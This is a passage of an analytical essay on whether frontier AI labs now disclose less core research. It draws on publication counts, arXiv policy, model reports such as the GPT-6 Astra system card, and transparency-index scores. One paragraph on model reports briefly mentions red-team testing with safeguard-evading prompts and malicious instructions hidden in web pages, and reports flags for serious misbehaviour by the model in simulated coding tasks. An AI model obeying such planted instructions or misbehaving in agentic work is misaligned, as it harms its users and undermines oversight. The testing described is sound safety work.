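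OpenAI's share of the citations is also weak evidence of how much it publishes now. Citations build up for years, and the GPT-3 paper dates from 2020. Even if OpenAI had published nothing since 2022, its older papers might well have kept it in first place.

Only eight OpenAI researchers had five or more qualifying papers. That seems very low for a company of its size, but it is partly because the lead-author rule favors small teams. The rule credits only two of the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei. A lab that moved its staff from many small projects to a few big ones would have fewer researchers over the five-paper threshold even if it published every result.

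The startup study's biggest limitation is that it leaves out public companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. Cottier and colleagues count about 28,700 papers from those three companies and DeepMind, nearly 14 times as many as all the startups combined. The ratio is rough because the two studies used different periods and different rules for crediting papers, but the startup study clearly omits most of industry's published AI research. It also can't be used to test the claim that Google or Meta publishes less than it used to.

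### Industry in the AI Index

Stanford HAI includes all three companies in its counts, but mostly reports on industry as a whole. AI publications in computer science grew from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024. Industry produced 11.5% of the 2024 papers with known author affiliations, compared with 68.1% for academia and 12.4% for government institutions. Industry's share was about a quarter in the United States and 18% in China.

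This is far below the figure of about 42% for papers with an industry author in the hand-checked sample from five leading conferences. The two figures measure different things, since the AI Index also covers thousands of journals and minor conferences where companies rarely publish. Its sector percentages also add up to 100, so it can't be counting joint papers under both industry and academia, as a simple any-author count would.

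Missing data are a bigger worry. In 2024, OpenAlex had no author country for 39.3% of publications, a spike that Stanford HAI attributes to probable changes in the database's coverage. If the same papers also lack a sector, industry's share of the total could be anywhere from 7%, if companies wrote none of them, to 46%, if companies wrote them all. The true share is probably near the bottom of that range. But a year-to-year change of two or three percentage points could easily come from the database, particularly if it handles company preprints as badly as it once handled OpenAI's.

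The change is much larger in the report's list of the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year, where industry on its own produced 17 in 2021, 19 in 2022 and six in 2024. Companies continued to dominate model building over the same period, and in 2025 they produced 87 of the 95 notable models in the report.

This is the best sign of a decline in any of these databases, because it concerns papers that other researchers found useful. Companies may now be holding back their best work, or they may have moved to joint papers with universities, which the report counts separately. Google had seven papers in the 2024 list, one more than the total for industry, so at least one of Google's must have been a joint paper. Companies may also have published their most influential research on their own websites, where OpenAlex could miss it.

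The list is also rather unstable. Australia went from two papers in 2023 to 14 in 2024, and it seems unlikely that Australian research improved that much in a year. The 2024 papers are still accumulating citations, so industry's count of six could change. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic are not among the 15 organisations that Stanford HAI charts, though missing labels are a possible reason, particularly for OpenAI.

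### arXiv's growth and its new limit

Counts for 2025 and later will have to account for faster growth in arXiv submissions. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, attributes part of the increase to AI tools that make research faster and easier.

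Submissions to arXiv's AI category grew even faster, rising more than sixfold in two years, according to Avasthi (2026). A lab that posted the same number of papers there in both years would have lost over five sixths of its share. A study that reports company preprints as a percentage of arXiv can therefore show a steep decline even if the companies posted as many papers as before.

On October 1, 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month in all subjects. Boboris describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv works out better practices and improves its moderation. Submitters may also have no more than three papers under consideration at once. Avasthi, who opposes the policy, points out that rejected papers count towards the monthly total.

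The limit shouldn't greatly reduce what a big lab can post. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns submitting, as telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do. A lab with 60 papers in a month would need 30 people to submit them. The rule will be harder on someone who writes many papers alone, or on a small team in which one person handles all the submissions.

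It may still change when papers appear. AI researchers often finish several papers at once, just before a conference deadline, and some of those papers will now have to wait until the next month. A paper delayed from December to January counts toward the next year. A six-month embargo at a lab would delay papers in the same way on a larger scale, and nobody could distinguish the two from a count of preprints by date.

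*Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that arXiv received about 42,000 new papers in October 2026, the limit's first month, which is about 4% more than in September. Nobody knows how many it would have received without the limit. If the limit eventually reduces the number of mass-produced papers, the labs' share of arXiv papers will rise, and they will look more open without having released anything more.

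For these years, the number of papers a lab posts will be a better guide than its share, but it can mislead too. Researchers at the labs use the same AI tools as everyone else and can presumably write papers faster than before, so a lab that posts as many papers in 2027 as in 2024 may be publishing a smaller part of what it finds. If its researchers get tired of arXiv's limits and put some papers only on the company's website, its arXiv count will fall even though anyone can still read the work.

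## What the labs' papers are about, and what appears outside papers

A lab can publish less core research without publishing fewer papers overall. Suppose it released 200 papers in both 2018 and 2025, but the number of core papers fell from 60 to 15. A count of all its papers would not reveal this 75% drop. Detecting it requires sorting each year's papers by subject, which no study appears to have done for core research at any frontier lab.

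### How to sort papers by subject

The simplest method is to search titles and abstracts for keywords. This takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but the same word can mean different things. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted words in 424 articles on OpenAI's website and found "policy" 143 times in 2017 but only 10 times in 2020. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, a "policy" is the system's rule for choosing its next action. OpenAI worked on little besides reinforcement learning in its early years, so the drop probably doesn't mean it lost interest in government.

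Keyword searches also miss papers that use other words. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) searched for generative AI papers using terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer". That search would miss a paper like the one that introduced layer normalisation in 2016, because its abstract contains none of the terms. Layer normalisation keeps the numbers inside a network within a stable range, and Cottier and colleagues list it among the Google innovations that large language model developers adopted most often.

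A second method uses software to cluster papers that cite each other or the same earlier work, and a person then gives each cluster a subject. Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya did this for AI safety research in 2022. The clusters don't depend on the authors' vocabulary, but they follow communities of researchers, and those who make models more capable read many of the same papers as those who try to make them safe. A paper that both groups cite could end up in either cluster.

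The newest method is to have a language model read every paper and classify it using a written definition. Coakley and colleagues sorted their 56,800 conference papers this way by type of research and affiliation, but not by subject. They estimated that the input text would cost $11,076 with Claude Opus 4 but about $222 with the Gemini model they chose, so money is not the main obstacle to counting core papers.

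Classification errors may be a bigger problem. Suppose 100 of a lab's 1,000 papers are core, and a language model finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 135 papers, a third of them by mistake. If the lab later publishes 50 core papers out of 1,000, the model flags about 93, so the measured count falls by 31% when the true count has fallen by 50%.

Much of the data needed for a better count already exists. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, released a topic label, outlet and year for every conference paper they studied. Another team could match those papers to their authors' employers, though it would still have to decide which topics are core.

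The companies' own labels are less helpful. Using the Internet Archive's old copies of web pages, Wilfley and colleagues found that OpenAI first tagged its 2023 article "Planning for AGI and beyond" as "Safety & Alignment" and later changed the tag to "Safety".

### Papers on the boundary

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the hardest paper to classify. The team asked people to write good answers and to rank a model's attempts, then trained the model to produce answers that people would rank highly. Cottier and colleagues treat the paper as one of OpenAI's key innovations, which makes it core research, while Strauss and colleagues treat it as alignment, the work of getting a model to behave as people intend. Both classifications are reasonable, because the method made models both more useful and better behaved.

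Anthropic's Constitutional AI paper, also from 2022, raises the same difficulty. It describes training a model to criticise and revise its own answers according to a list of principles, then using AI feedback in place of much of the human feedback. The stated aim was a harmless assistant, but a cheap substitute for human labour in training could also help anyone build a more capable model.

Google's Croissant paper is a milder case. Core research includes work on data, but Croissant is a format for describing datasets, not a method for choosing which data to train on. The paper probably isn't core, although a language model given a loose definition might well flag it as core.

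Whether to count new alignment methods as core research matters because the labs publish a lot of alignment research. Counting them could make a lab appear to publish plenty of core research after it stopped describing its architectures and data. But if they are excluded, Ouyang's paper no longer counts as part of OpenAI's core work, which seems absurd.

### Generative AI papers from five companies

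Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025. Of these, 2,540 came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and 6,899 from six American universities. The team took most of the papers from OpenAlex and added research from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI, leaving out system cards and product promotion.

Most of the analysis divides the credit for each paper equally among its authors. If two of a paper's ten authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets a fifth of a paper. An any-author count would give it a whole paper, and a lead-author count would give it one or none.

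| Company | Papers, with credit divided | Average citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (with the rest of Google) | 969 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 32 |
| Meta | 64 | 196 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 131 |

Meta's total is far too low. The team did not collect papers from Meta's website and warns that it probably underestimates the companies' research as a result. The data also contain only an earlier version of Ouyang's paper, with no citations attached, though the paper had about 13,000.

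The yearly figures appear only on a chart, which shows a fall between 2023 and 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues suggest that DeepMind may be publishing less to protect its competitive position, and that its move from pure research to running Gemini probably contributed. But Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also show notable declines, and these universities are unlikely to have become secretive or lost interest in generative AI in 2024. OpenAlex may have been slow to record that year's papers or their authors' affiliations. DeepMind's steeper fall could still be real, but the chart is weak evidence for it.

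To find papers on safety and reliability, the team first kept only those containing words such as "risk", "bias" and "evaluation", which removed about half of the papers. The team then used a small OpenAI model to filter out about two thirds of the remainder, leaving 1,178 papers, 383 of them from the companies. The model was also used to classify each paper into one of eight categories, based only on the paper's title and abstract.

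The companies' safety papers were mostly about alignment and testing models, and both subjects grew quickly. Universities did much more of the work on ethics and bias. When credit for shared papers is divided, safety papers made up about 17% of the companies' output and 12% of the universities'. The remaining 83% of company papers can't be used to measure core research, since it would include a paper on using a language model in finance. The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025) did not separate fundamental research from applied research, according to a footnote.

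That summary also misstates one of the study's main findings with its claim that 96% of the companies' safety research stops before a model reaches the public. The study searched all the companies' generative AI papers, not just the safety ones, for words about real-world problems such as medical use, misinformation and copyright. It found the equivalent of 67 papers out of 1,527, or about 4%. Most of the matching papers on finance and medicine were not in the safety category.

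Even a good count of core papers would have to allow for changes in the whole field. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) used a language model to group AI papers from 2020 to 2025 by topic. It found a general shift from improving model architectures towards perception, reasoning and interaction, with safety and robustness growing fastest. A lab that followed this trend would publish a smaller share of architecture papers even if it withheld nothing, so a fair test would compare its share with that of universities over the same years.

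Cottier and colleagues' list of innovations comes closest to a record of core research, but it stops in mid-2023 and includes only published techniques.

### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model, which solve or make partial progress on 372 mathematics problems. Cottier and colleagues found 163 AI papers from OpenAI between its founding and mid-2023, less than a quarter as many. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. One manuscript proves that the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros in a strip of any fixed width.

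The release covers how OpenAI used the model but includes almost nothing about how to build one like it. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average amount of computing used per result (about three hours of ChatGPT Pro) and says that the repository includes figures on how many problems the company tried and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results. Leech and colleagues add that OpenAI published its prompts for the same ten. The announcement leaves out the architecture, training data and training method, though a separate post, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the date training began, August 28.

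A researcher tracking OpenAI's output could reasonably count the release as 722 manuscripts, 372 results or one web post. A count of arXiv preprints might include none of it, because OpenAI put the manuscripts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Under arXiv's new limit of two papers per submitter per month, posting them all there in one month would have taken 361 submitters.

The release could also make OpenAI look more secretive than before. If the company published 100 other papers in 2026 and ten of them were core, its core share would be 10% without the mathematics papers and 1.2% with them. The number of core papers is therefore a safer measure than their share, at least when a model can write hundreds of papers on other subjects.

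### Research published as posts

From December 2015 to July 2025, Wilfley and colleagues found 424 articles in the news and research sections of OpenAI's website, compared with 137 arXiv preprints. The site also linked to 43 publications, 29 of them PDFs on OpenAI's own servers and 14 of them web pages. These counts give only a rough idea of how much OpenAI publishes outside papers, because many of the articles aren't research, such as one announcing a new chief compliance officer, and some of the publications appeared both on the site and on arXiv. We also can't tell from totals for a whole decade whether posts have been replacing papers.

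A database can miss all of a lab's papers. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, so a count based on OpenAlex alone would have put Anthropic's total at zero.

Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face calls this trend "blogification". In the *Science* article that Roughly Daily reprinted, he argues that whether companies publish in journals or on blogs matters less than whether they release enough code, data or model weights for other people to verify their work and build on it. Hugging Face hosts all three, so he has an interest in the answer, but he seems to be right, because a blog post with working code is more useful than a conference paper without it.

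His test still needs some care, because code, data and weights are useful for different things. With the weights, an outsider can run a model, measure its abilities and train it further. An outsider who wanted to repeat the original training would need the data and the code, and probably a great deal of money. A company that releases only weights may be giving away a valuable product while keeping its core research private.

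Checking a result is also different from repeating the work that produced it, as some of the labs' prominent 2026 results show.

| Item, 2026 | Subject | Outlet | What an outsider can check | Can an outsider repeat the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's First Proof attempts, February | Mathematics | Web post | The proofs, with expert help | No, the model was internal |
| Anthropic's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | Mathematics | Tweet | The example, by calculation | Perhaps, with access to Claude Fable 5 |
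| OpenAI's ten advances, August | Mathematics and computer science | Web post with manuscripts | The proofs, by computer | No, it used an internal version of Astra |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, October | Mathematics and computer science | GitHub | The proofs, 42% of the results by computer | No, the model is unreleased |

OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) covers ten research-level problems set by mathematicians. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, puts the cost of finding the ten solutions it presents at roughly $2,000.

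None of the four is core research, but they are only a few well-known examples, so we can't use them to estimate what proportion of the labs' posts are core. OpenAI's labels don't help much either, since it files both the October mathematics and a mental-health benchmark under "Publication" on its website. Google still puts much of its research through peer review, including over 130 papers at ICML 2026, and each of those would have to be classified separately.

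Mathematicians have objected to the closed models. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI's own advisory group asked developers to stop trying advanced problems on proprietary systems, and OpenAI declined. Some mathematicians also doubt that they can build on the AI-generated results without the model. That objection seems weak for a proof, which contains everything needed to check it, but it would be much stronger for a claim about a new training method, because a reader who can't repeat the training has to trust the company's reported result.

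### Peer review and speed

Peer reviewers rarely repeat an experiment, but they can ask for a missing comparison, the size of a dataset or the hardware used, and they can reject a paper whose authors refuse. Nobody outside a company can demand these things before it publishes a post. The company can also change a post after people have cited it, and readers may never know unless the company keeps a record of the change.

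OpenAI does keep a public record of its mathematics. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company announced a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Leech and colleagues counted another 14 manuscripts that needed repairs within days, which they consider normal for difficult mathematics.

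Mathematics also has a partial substitute for reviewers. In the programming language Lean, a computer can check every step of a proof, and 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. Core AI research has nothing similar. For example, no program can confirm from the text of a lab's report that a new training method halves the cost of a model.

Companies gain time by publishing without peer review, which can take months or even years. OpenAI released the 722 manuscripts 39 days after it started training the model. Strauss and colleagues' study shows the delay on a smaller scale. They released it as a working paper in spring 2025, with data up to March of that year, and a reader at Oregon State University soon spotted an error. The peer-reviewed version, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026), came out the following year, when its data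 were at least nine months old.

Speed is a better reason to skip journals than to skip preprints, because a lab can usually post a preprint within days and still send it to a conference later. The more important difference between preprints and blog posts may be that readers expect a preprint to explain its methods, while a lab can announce a result in a blog post without explaining how it got it.

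## Technical detail in model reports

A model report is often the only place a developer describes how it built a model. Comparing old and new reports is therefore a fairly direct test of whether labs disclose less core research, and it works even for a lab that publishes hundreds of papers on other subjects. Its main weakness is that a few reports from one company can't represent the industry, so researchers at Stanford and elsewhere have scored many developers on a common list of questions.

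### From GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) described OpenAI's GPT-3 in enough detail for another well-funded lab to attempt something similar. The model has 175 billion parameters in 96 layers and reads up to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. Its design follows GPT-2's, except that some layers use sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the others. A table gives the dimensions, batch size and learning rate for this model and seven smaller ones.

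The paper is just as specific about data. OpenAI trained each model on 300 billion tokens. A filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplied 60% of them. Another 22% came from pages that OpenAI had collected by following links, 8% from each of two collections of books, and 3% from English Wikipedia. A reader can also work out how often training used each source. Wikipedia contained about 3 billion tokens but supplied about 9 billion, so training went through it roughly three times. Common Crawl contained 410 billion and supplied 180 billion, so less than half of it was used. OpenAI had deliberately favoured the text it considered better, and competitors would like to know about that kind of decision.

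Even this paper had gaps. It identifies the book collections only as Books1 and Books2, and OpenAI did not release the training code.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described GPT-4 as a transformer trained on data that included public and licensed material, then fine-tuned using human feedback. It gave no further details about the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. OpenAI planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

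The same report has a section on predicting a model's performance before training it, which is core research. OpenAI fitted a curve to the results of small models:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here C is the compute used in training, L is the model's error at predicting the next token, and c is the error that would remain however much compute OpenAI used. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. But the section doesn't give the values of a, b and c, and the charts show compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Competitors learned that such predictions were possible at this scale, which was probably useful, but they couldn't work out GPT-4's training compute from the curve.

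OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers data and training in about 110 words, plus a note on comparing test scores. In the only sentence specifically about Astra, OpenAI says little more than that it used diverse datasets and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. The rest explains that OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a separate seven-page form, has more about the data because the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish such a summary.

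| Item | GPT-3 paper, 2020 | GPT-4 report, 2023 | GPT-6 Astra card, training section, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra EU form, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 175 billion | Withheld | Absent | Absent |
| Architecture | 96 layers, with dimensions | "Transformer-style" | Absent | Absent |
| Amount of training data | 300 billion tokens | Withheld | Absent | Over 10 trillion tokens of text |
| Composition of data | Five sources, with percentages | Public and licensed | "Diverse datasets" | Kinds of source, without percentages |
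| Training compute | Shown on a chart | Withheld | Absent | Absent |
| Hardware | Nvidia V100 chips in a Microsoft cluster | Withheld | Absent | Absent |
| Post-training | None | Human feedback, without details | Reinforcement learning, without details | Some sources of data |
| Training code | Not released | Not released | Absent | Absent |

"Absent" means only that the item is missing from that section or form, since a company may mention it elsewhere. For example, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reports OpenAI's statement that it trained the model on more than 100,000 graphics chips at a site in Texas, which the card's training section does not mention.

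The table compares different kinds of document, which probably explains some of the difference in style. Brown and colleagues wrote a research paper to test whether bigger language models would be better at learning a task from a few examples, and they could hardly have done that without saying how big their models were. The GPT-4 report and the Astra card accompanied products. But this doesn't explain why OpenAI had to list what it was leaving out of the GPT-4 report. The change of genre could also be part of the decline. If a lab used to introduce its best model in a research paper and now does so in a safety document, readers still lose the technical detail.

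The training code row shows no decline because OpenAI didn't release the code for any of the three models. Most of the loss of detail happened between 2020 and 2023. By 2026 there was little left to withhold, so a study that began with GPT-4 could easily show little change in OpenAI's openness.

### What the EU form adds

Developers choose ranges on the form instead of giving exact amounts. OpenAI chose the highest of three ranges for text, "more than 10 trillion tokens". The five sources for GPT-3 contained about 500 billion tokens, so Astra's training data included at least 20 times as much text. OpenAI would have chosen the same range if it were 200 times as much. The middle range, from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, is so wide that a developer could multiply its data by a thousand and still choose the same range.

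OpenAI named only one public dataset, Common Crawl, which it had also used for GPT-3. The form asks for a summary of the most relevant domain names the company had crawled, but OpenAI listed kinds of website instead, such as patent repositories, government resources and community sites. When asked whether it had signed commercial licences for data, OpenAI ticked "other" rather than yes or no, and explained that it has broad partnerships that may include access to material that isn't public.

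Some of the other answers are more informative. OpenAI disclosed that it had generated training data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and had used more specialised models, some from other companies, where good data was scarce. It may have used conversations from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, subject to users' privacy settings. It also worked with experienced professionals to create examples of office work.

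Using older models to make data for a new one is part of the training method, so this form contains some core research that the system card's training section leaves out. But it doesn't give the proportions, so developers could fill it in identically for a model trained on 1% synthetic data and one trained on 50%, even though the two recipes would be very different.

### Why reports have grown longer

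Many system cards are now as long as books. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the card that Anthropic published in June 2026, gives the card's length as 319 pages. In the card, Anthropic describes the training data as "a proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. The news article *Behold Mythos!* lists the models' parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

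Anthropic's other cards from 2026 seem to be similar. In the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, the section on training data and process starts on page 11 and the next section starts on page 12. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the November card, Mowshowitz (2026) covered this material under the heading "The Usual Model Training Summary" and found no meaningful differences from earlier versions. These cards are evidence that Anthropic disclosed little about training throughout 2026, but they don't show a decline, because they include no earlier, more open version to compare with.

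Most of the extra pages are about what the models can do and how safely they behave. OpenAI reported testing Astra with prompts designed to get around its safeguards and with malicious instructions hidden in web pages and documents, and running separate tests for users under 18. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the previous model.

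Some of this does describe how OpenAI trained the model. The company explains that it used automated attackers to make Astra more resistant to manipulation. To check that the resistance wasn't limited to familiar attacks, it took half of the test prompts from an attacker that it hadn't used in training. Another lab could learn from this, but it wouldn't learn how OpenAI made the model more capable.

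New laws account for part of the growth. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to the Paypers article *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Anthropic's April card includes tests under the Frontier Compliance Framework it wrote to comply with this law. None of the three duties requires developers to disclose an architecture or a training method. The EU law does cover training data, but OpenAI met that duty with a separate form, which has no field for parameters, compute or hardware.

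The laws can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI attached an extensive system card to its GPT-4 report in March 2023, before either law existed. Anthropic's April card includes an assessment of the model's welfare and a section on users' experiences, neither of which the California law requires. More capable models also have dangerous abilities that nobody needed to test for in GPT-3. OpenAI says that Astra is its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems.

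OpenAI also keeps adding to a card after release. By the end of September 2026, less than four weeks after publishing the Astra card, it had added appendices on two other GPT-6 models and on an agent product called dots. Page count is therefore a poor measure of openness about research. Counting technical facts, as in the table, takes longer but is much more useful.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

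The Foundation Model Transparency Index applies this approach to many companies. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 developers on 100 questions, called indicators. A developer gets a point for each indicator that its disclosures satisfy. Each indicator has a short definition, notes on what counts as a satisfactory answer and an example of one.

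The indicators cover much more than research. Of these, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, including data, computing power and labour, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and what the developer does about misuse. They include the water consumed in the final training run and protection for whistleblowers. Only about ten correspond to the eight items in the table of OpenAI's reports, so a developer could in principle disclose none of those items and score about 90.

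The way the team gathers information has changed with each edition:

- In 2023, the team compiled public information on ten developers, scored it, and sent each company its scores to rebut.
- In 2024, it asked companies to submit their own reports, and 14 did. They could include facts that they had never published before.
- In 2025, it asked again, and seven of the 13 companies it scored submitted reports. For the other six, which included Anthropic and DeepSeek, the team searched for the information itself, with help from AI agents whose findings people then checked.

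The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. A large part of the rise in 2024 came from the new procedure. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some of it must have been easy to disclose, such as several companies' statements that they used no human labour to create training data.

In 2025, the companies fell into three groups. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which all sell mainly to businesses, averaged 78, and IBM's 95 was the highest score in the index's history. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. The best-known labs were thus in the middle group. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little incentive to aim for a high one.

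Companies were least open about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. Lawsuits over training data give them a separate reason not to disclose it. Anthropic settled one such lawsuit for $1.5 billion.

### How much of the 2025 fall is real?

The exact average in 2025 was 40.69, about 17 points lower than in 2024, partly because the team scored different companies. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new to the index. Midjourney and xAI scored 14 each, while Alibaba and DeepSeek averaged about 30. Without these four, the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall. Some of the other half may be due to companies that the team scored in 2024 but not in 2025, such as the German developer Aleph Alpha.

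Changes within individual companies are better evidence, because newcomers and departures don't affect them. Wan and colleagues list six companies whose scores fell.

| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 | Who compiled the 2025 information? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 | Amazon |
| Anthropic | −5 | Index team |
| Google | −6 | Google |
| OpenAI | −14 | OpenAI |
| Meta | −29 | Meta |
| Mistral | −37 | Index team |

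The last column matters because companies that write their own reports score considerably higher. They know where their disclosures are, and they can publish a missing fact that would earn a point. Anthropic and Mistral submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so their scores may have fallen partly because they put less effort into the index, rather than because they became less open with the public. This could easily explain Anthropic's five-point drop. But Meta and OpenAI submitted reports in both years and still lost 29 and 14 points.

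The changes to the indicators are harder to allow for. For 2025, the team added questions on where training data comes from, how people use the models, and how companies monitor them after release. It also merged several older questions about risks and limitations and made others more demanding. For example, two earlier indicators required a developer to describe its model's capabilities. Their replacement requires it to disclose which capabilities it deliberately optimised during post-training, information a company might well consider a trade secret. A company that disclosed the same facts in both years could therefore have lost points.

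Harder questions probably don't explain the whole decline, since Amazon lost two points and Meta lost 29 on the same questions. The new list may have suited some companies better than others, but probably not by that much. Meta's fall in particular looks real, because the company issued no technical report for Llama 4, and without one a developer will struggle to satisfy indicators about data, compute and methods.

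A late report is a milder problem. Google released a first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its model card until April, so outsiders used the model for a few weeks without knowing the results of Google's safety tests.

Among the six companies that the team scored in all three editions, Meta ranked first and OpenAI second in 2023, but in 2025 Meta ranked last and OpenAI second to last. Rankings depend less than averages on how hard the questions are, so this is some of the index's best evidence that these two companies became less open relative to other developers.

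Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had withdrawn facts. This is the strongest evidence, because the indicators on computing power stayed largely the same between years. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed that training its model had taken 6 × 10²³ calculations and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and it estimated the carbon emissions. In 2025, it disclosed none of these. Yet its total score rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025, so the total is a poor guide to any one kind of disclosure. Because AI21 Labs isn't a frontier lab, this example doesn't show that Google or OpenAI did the same.

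Developers also seem to give less attention now to overlap between their training data and the tests they report, even though their reports contain many more test results. A high score means less if the model has already seen the questions. Brown and colleagues devoted a section to the problem and admitted that a bug had left some test material in GPT-3's training data, and that retraining the model would have cost too much. OpenAI was less open about GPT-4's data, but it did disclose that parts of a benchmark called BIG-bench had got into the training set, and it left out the BIG-bench results. In 2025, Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies disclosed this overlap adequately, though the earlier reports might not have met their standard either.

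No 2026 edition of the index seems to have appeared yet, so the scores predate GPT-6 Astra, the 2026 Claude models and the first months of the California law.

### Open weights and Chinese developers

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can find its parameter count and architecture, but can learn very little from the weights about the other six items in the table of OpenAI's reports.

Training data is the most common omission. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data required by the Open Source Initiative's widely used definition of open-source AI. Its introduction also describes a national model from a public consortium in Switzerland, which released the model's weights, data and training code. Full disclosure is therefore possible, at least for a publicly funded group that doesn't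 have to protect a product from competitors.

In the 2025 index, open-weight developers scored higher on average than others, but their scores varied widely. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged only 30. The low average may seem odd, because DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have a reputation for describing their methods in detail.

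The index may understate how open non-American companies are about their research. American companies scored slightly higher, but Wan and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to indicators about what happens after release, such as usage policies. A developer could explain its training well and still score badly on those. For readers interested in core research, a score for the 34 indicators on data, compute and methods would be more useful than the total.

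Stanford HAI's *AI Index* offers a little evidence that Chinese developers now disclose more about training than American ones. It estimates that American models use more training compute than Chinese ones, but cautions that nobody can fully confirm this for recent years because American developers haven't reported their figures. Its chart of training-data sizes labels several fairly recent Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Z.ai's GLM-4.6, but the latest OpenAI model it labels is GPT-4, from 2023.

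But that chart includes GPT-4, whose dataset size OpenAI withheld, so the number must have come from somewhere other than the report. A point on the chart doesn't prove that the developer disclosed anything. DeepSeek's methods also matter less to this question than they might seem to. If a Chinese lab publishes a training method that OpenAI has kept secret, that reduces the loss to the field but doesn't make OpenAI more open.

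### Training code and estimated compute

Training code is one of the few details that anyone has tracked across hundreds of models. Stanford HAI uses a list of notable models from the research group Epoch AI, which selects them for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or high citation rates. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code, and only four with open-source training code. In 2020, about as many notable models were released with open-source training code as without any.

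The change is large, but it doesn't necessarily mean that frontier labs became more secretive about code. Companies now produce nearly all notable models, while universities working alone, which used to have a larger share, produced only one in 2025. Academics have more reason to release code, so the fraction of models with open code would have fallen even if no company had changed its practices. The best test would follow the same companies over time.

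Epoch AI also chooses the listed models by hand and does not try to include every model. In 2025, the most common arrangement was for developers to sell access to a model through their own servers, as they did for 45 of the 95 models. Most developers that do this would be unlikely to release the model's training code.

The largest reported parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for about three years. Stanford HAI thinks these figures understate the real growth in model size because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts of several of their most resource-intensive models.

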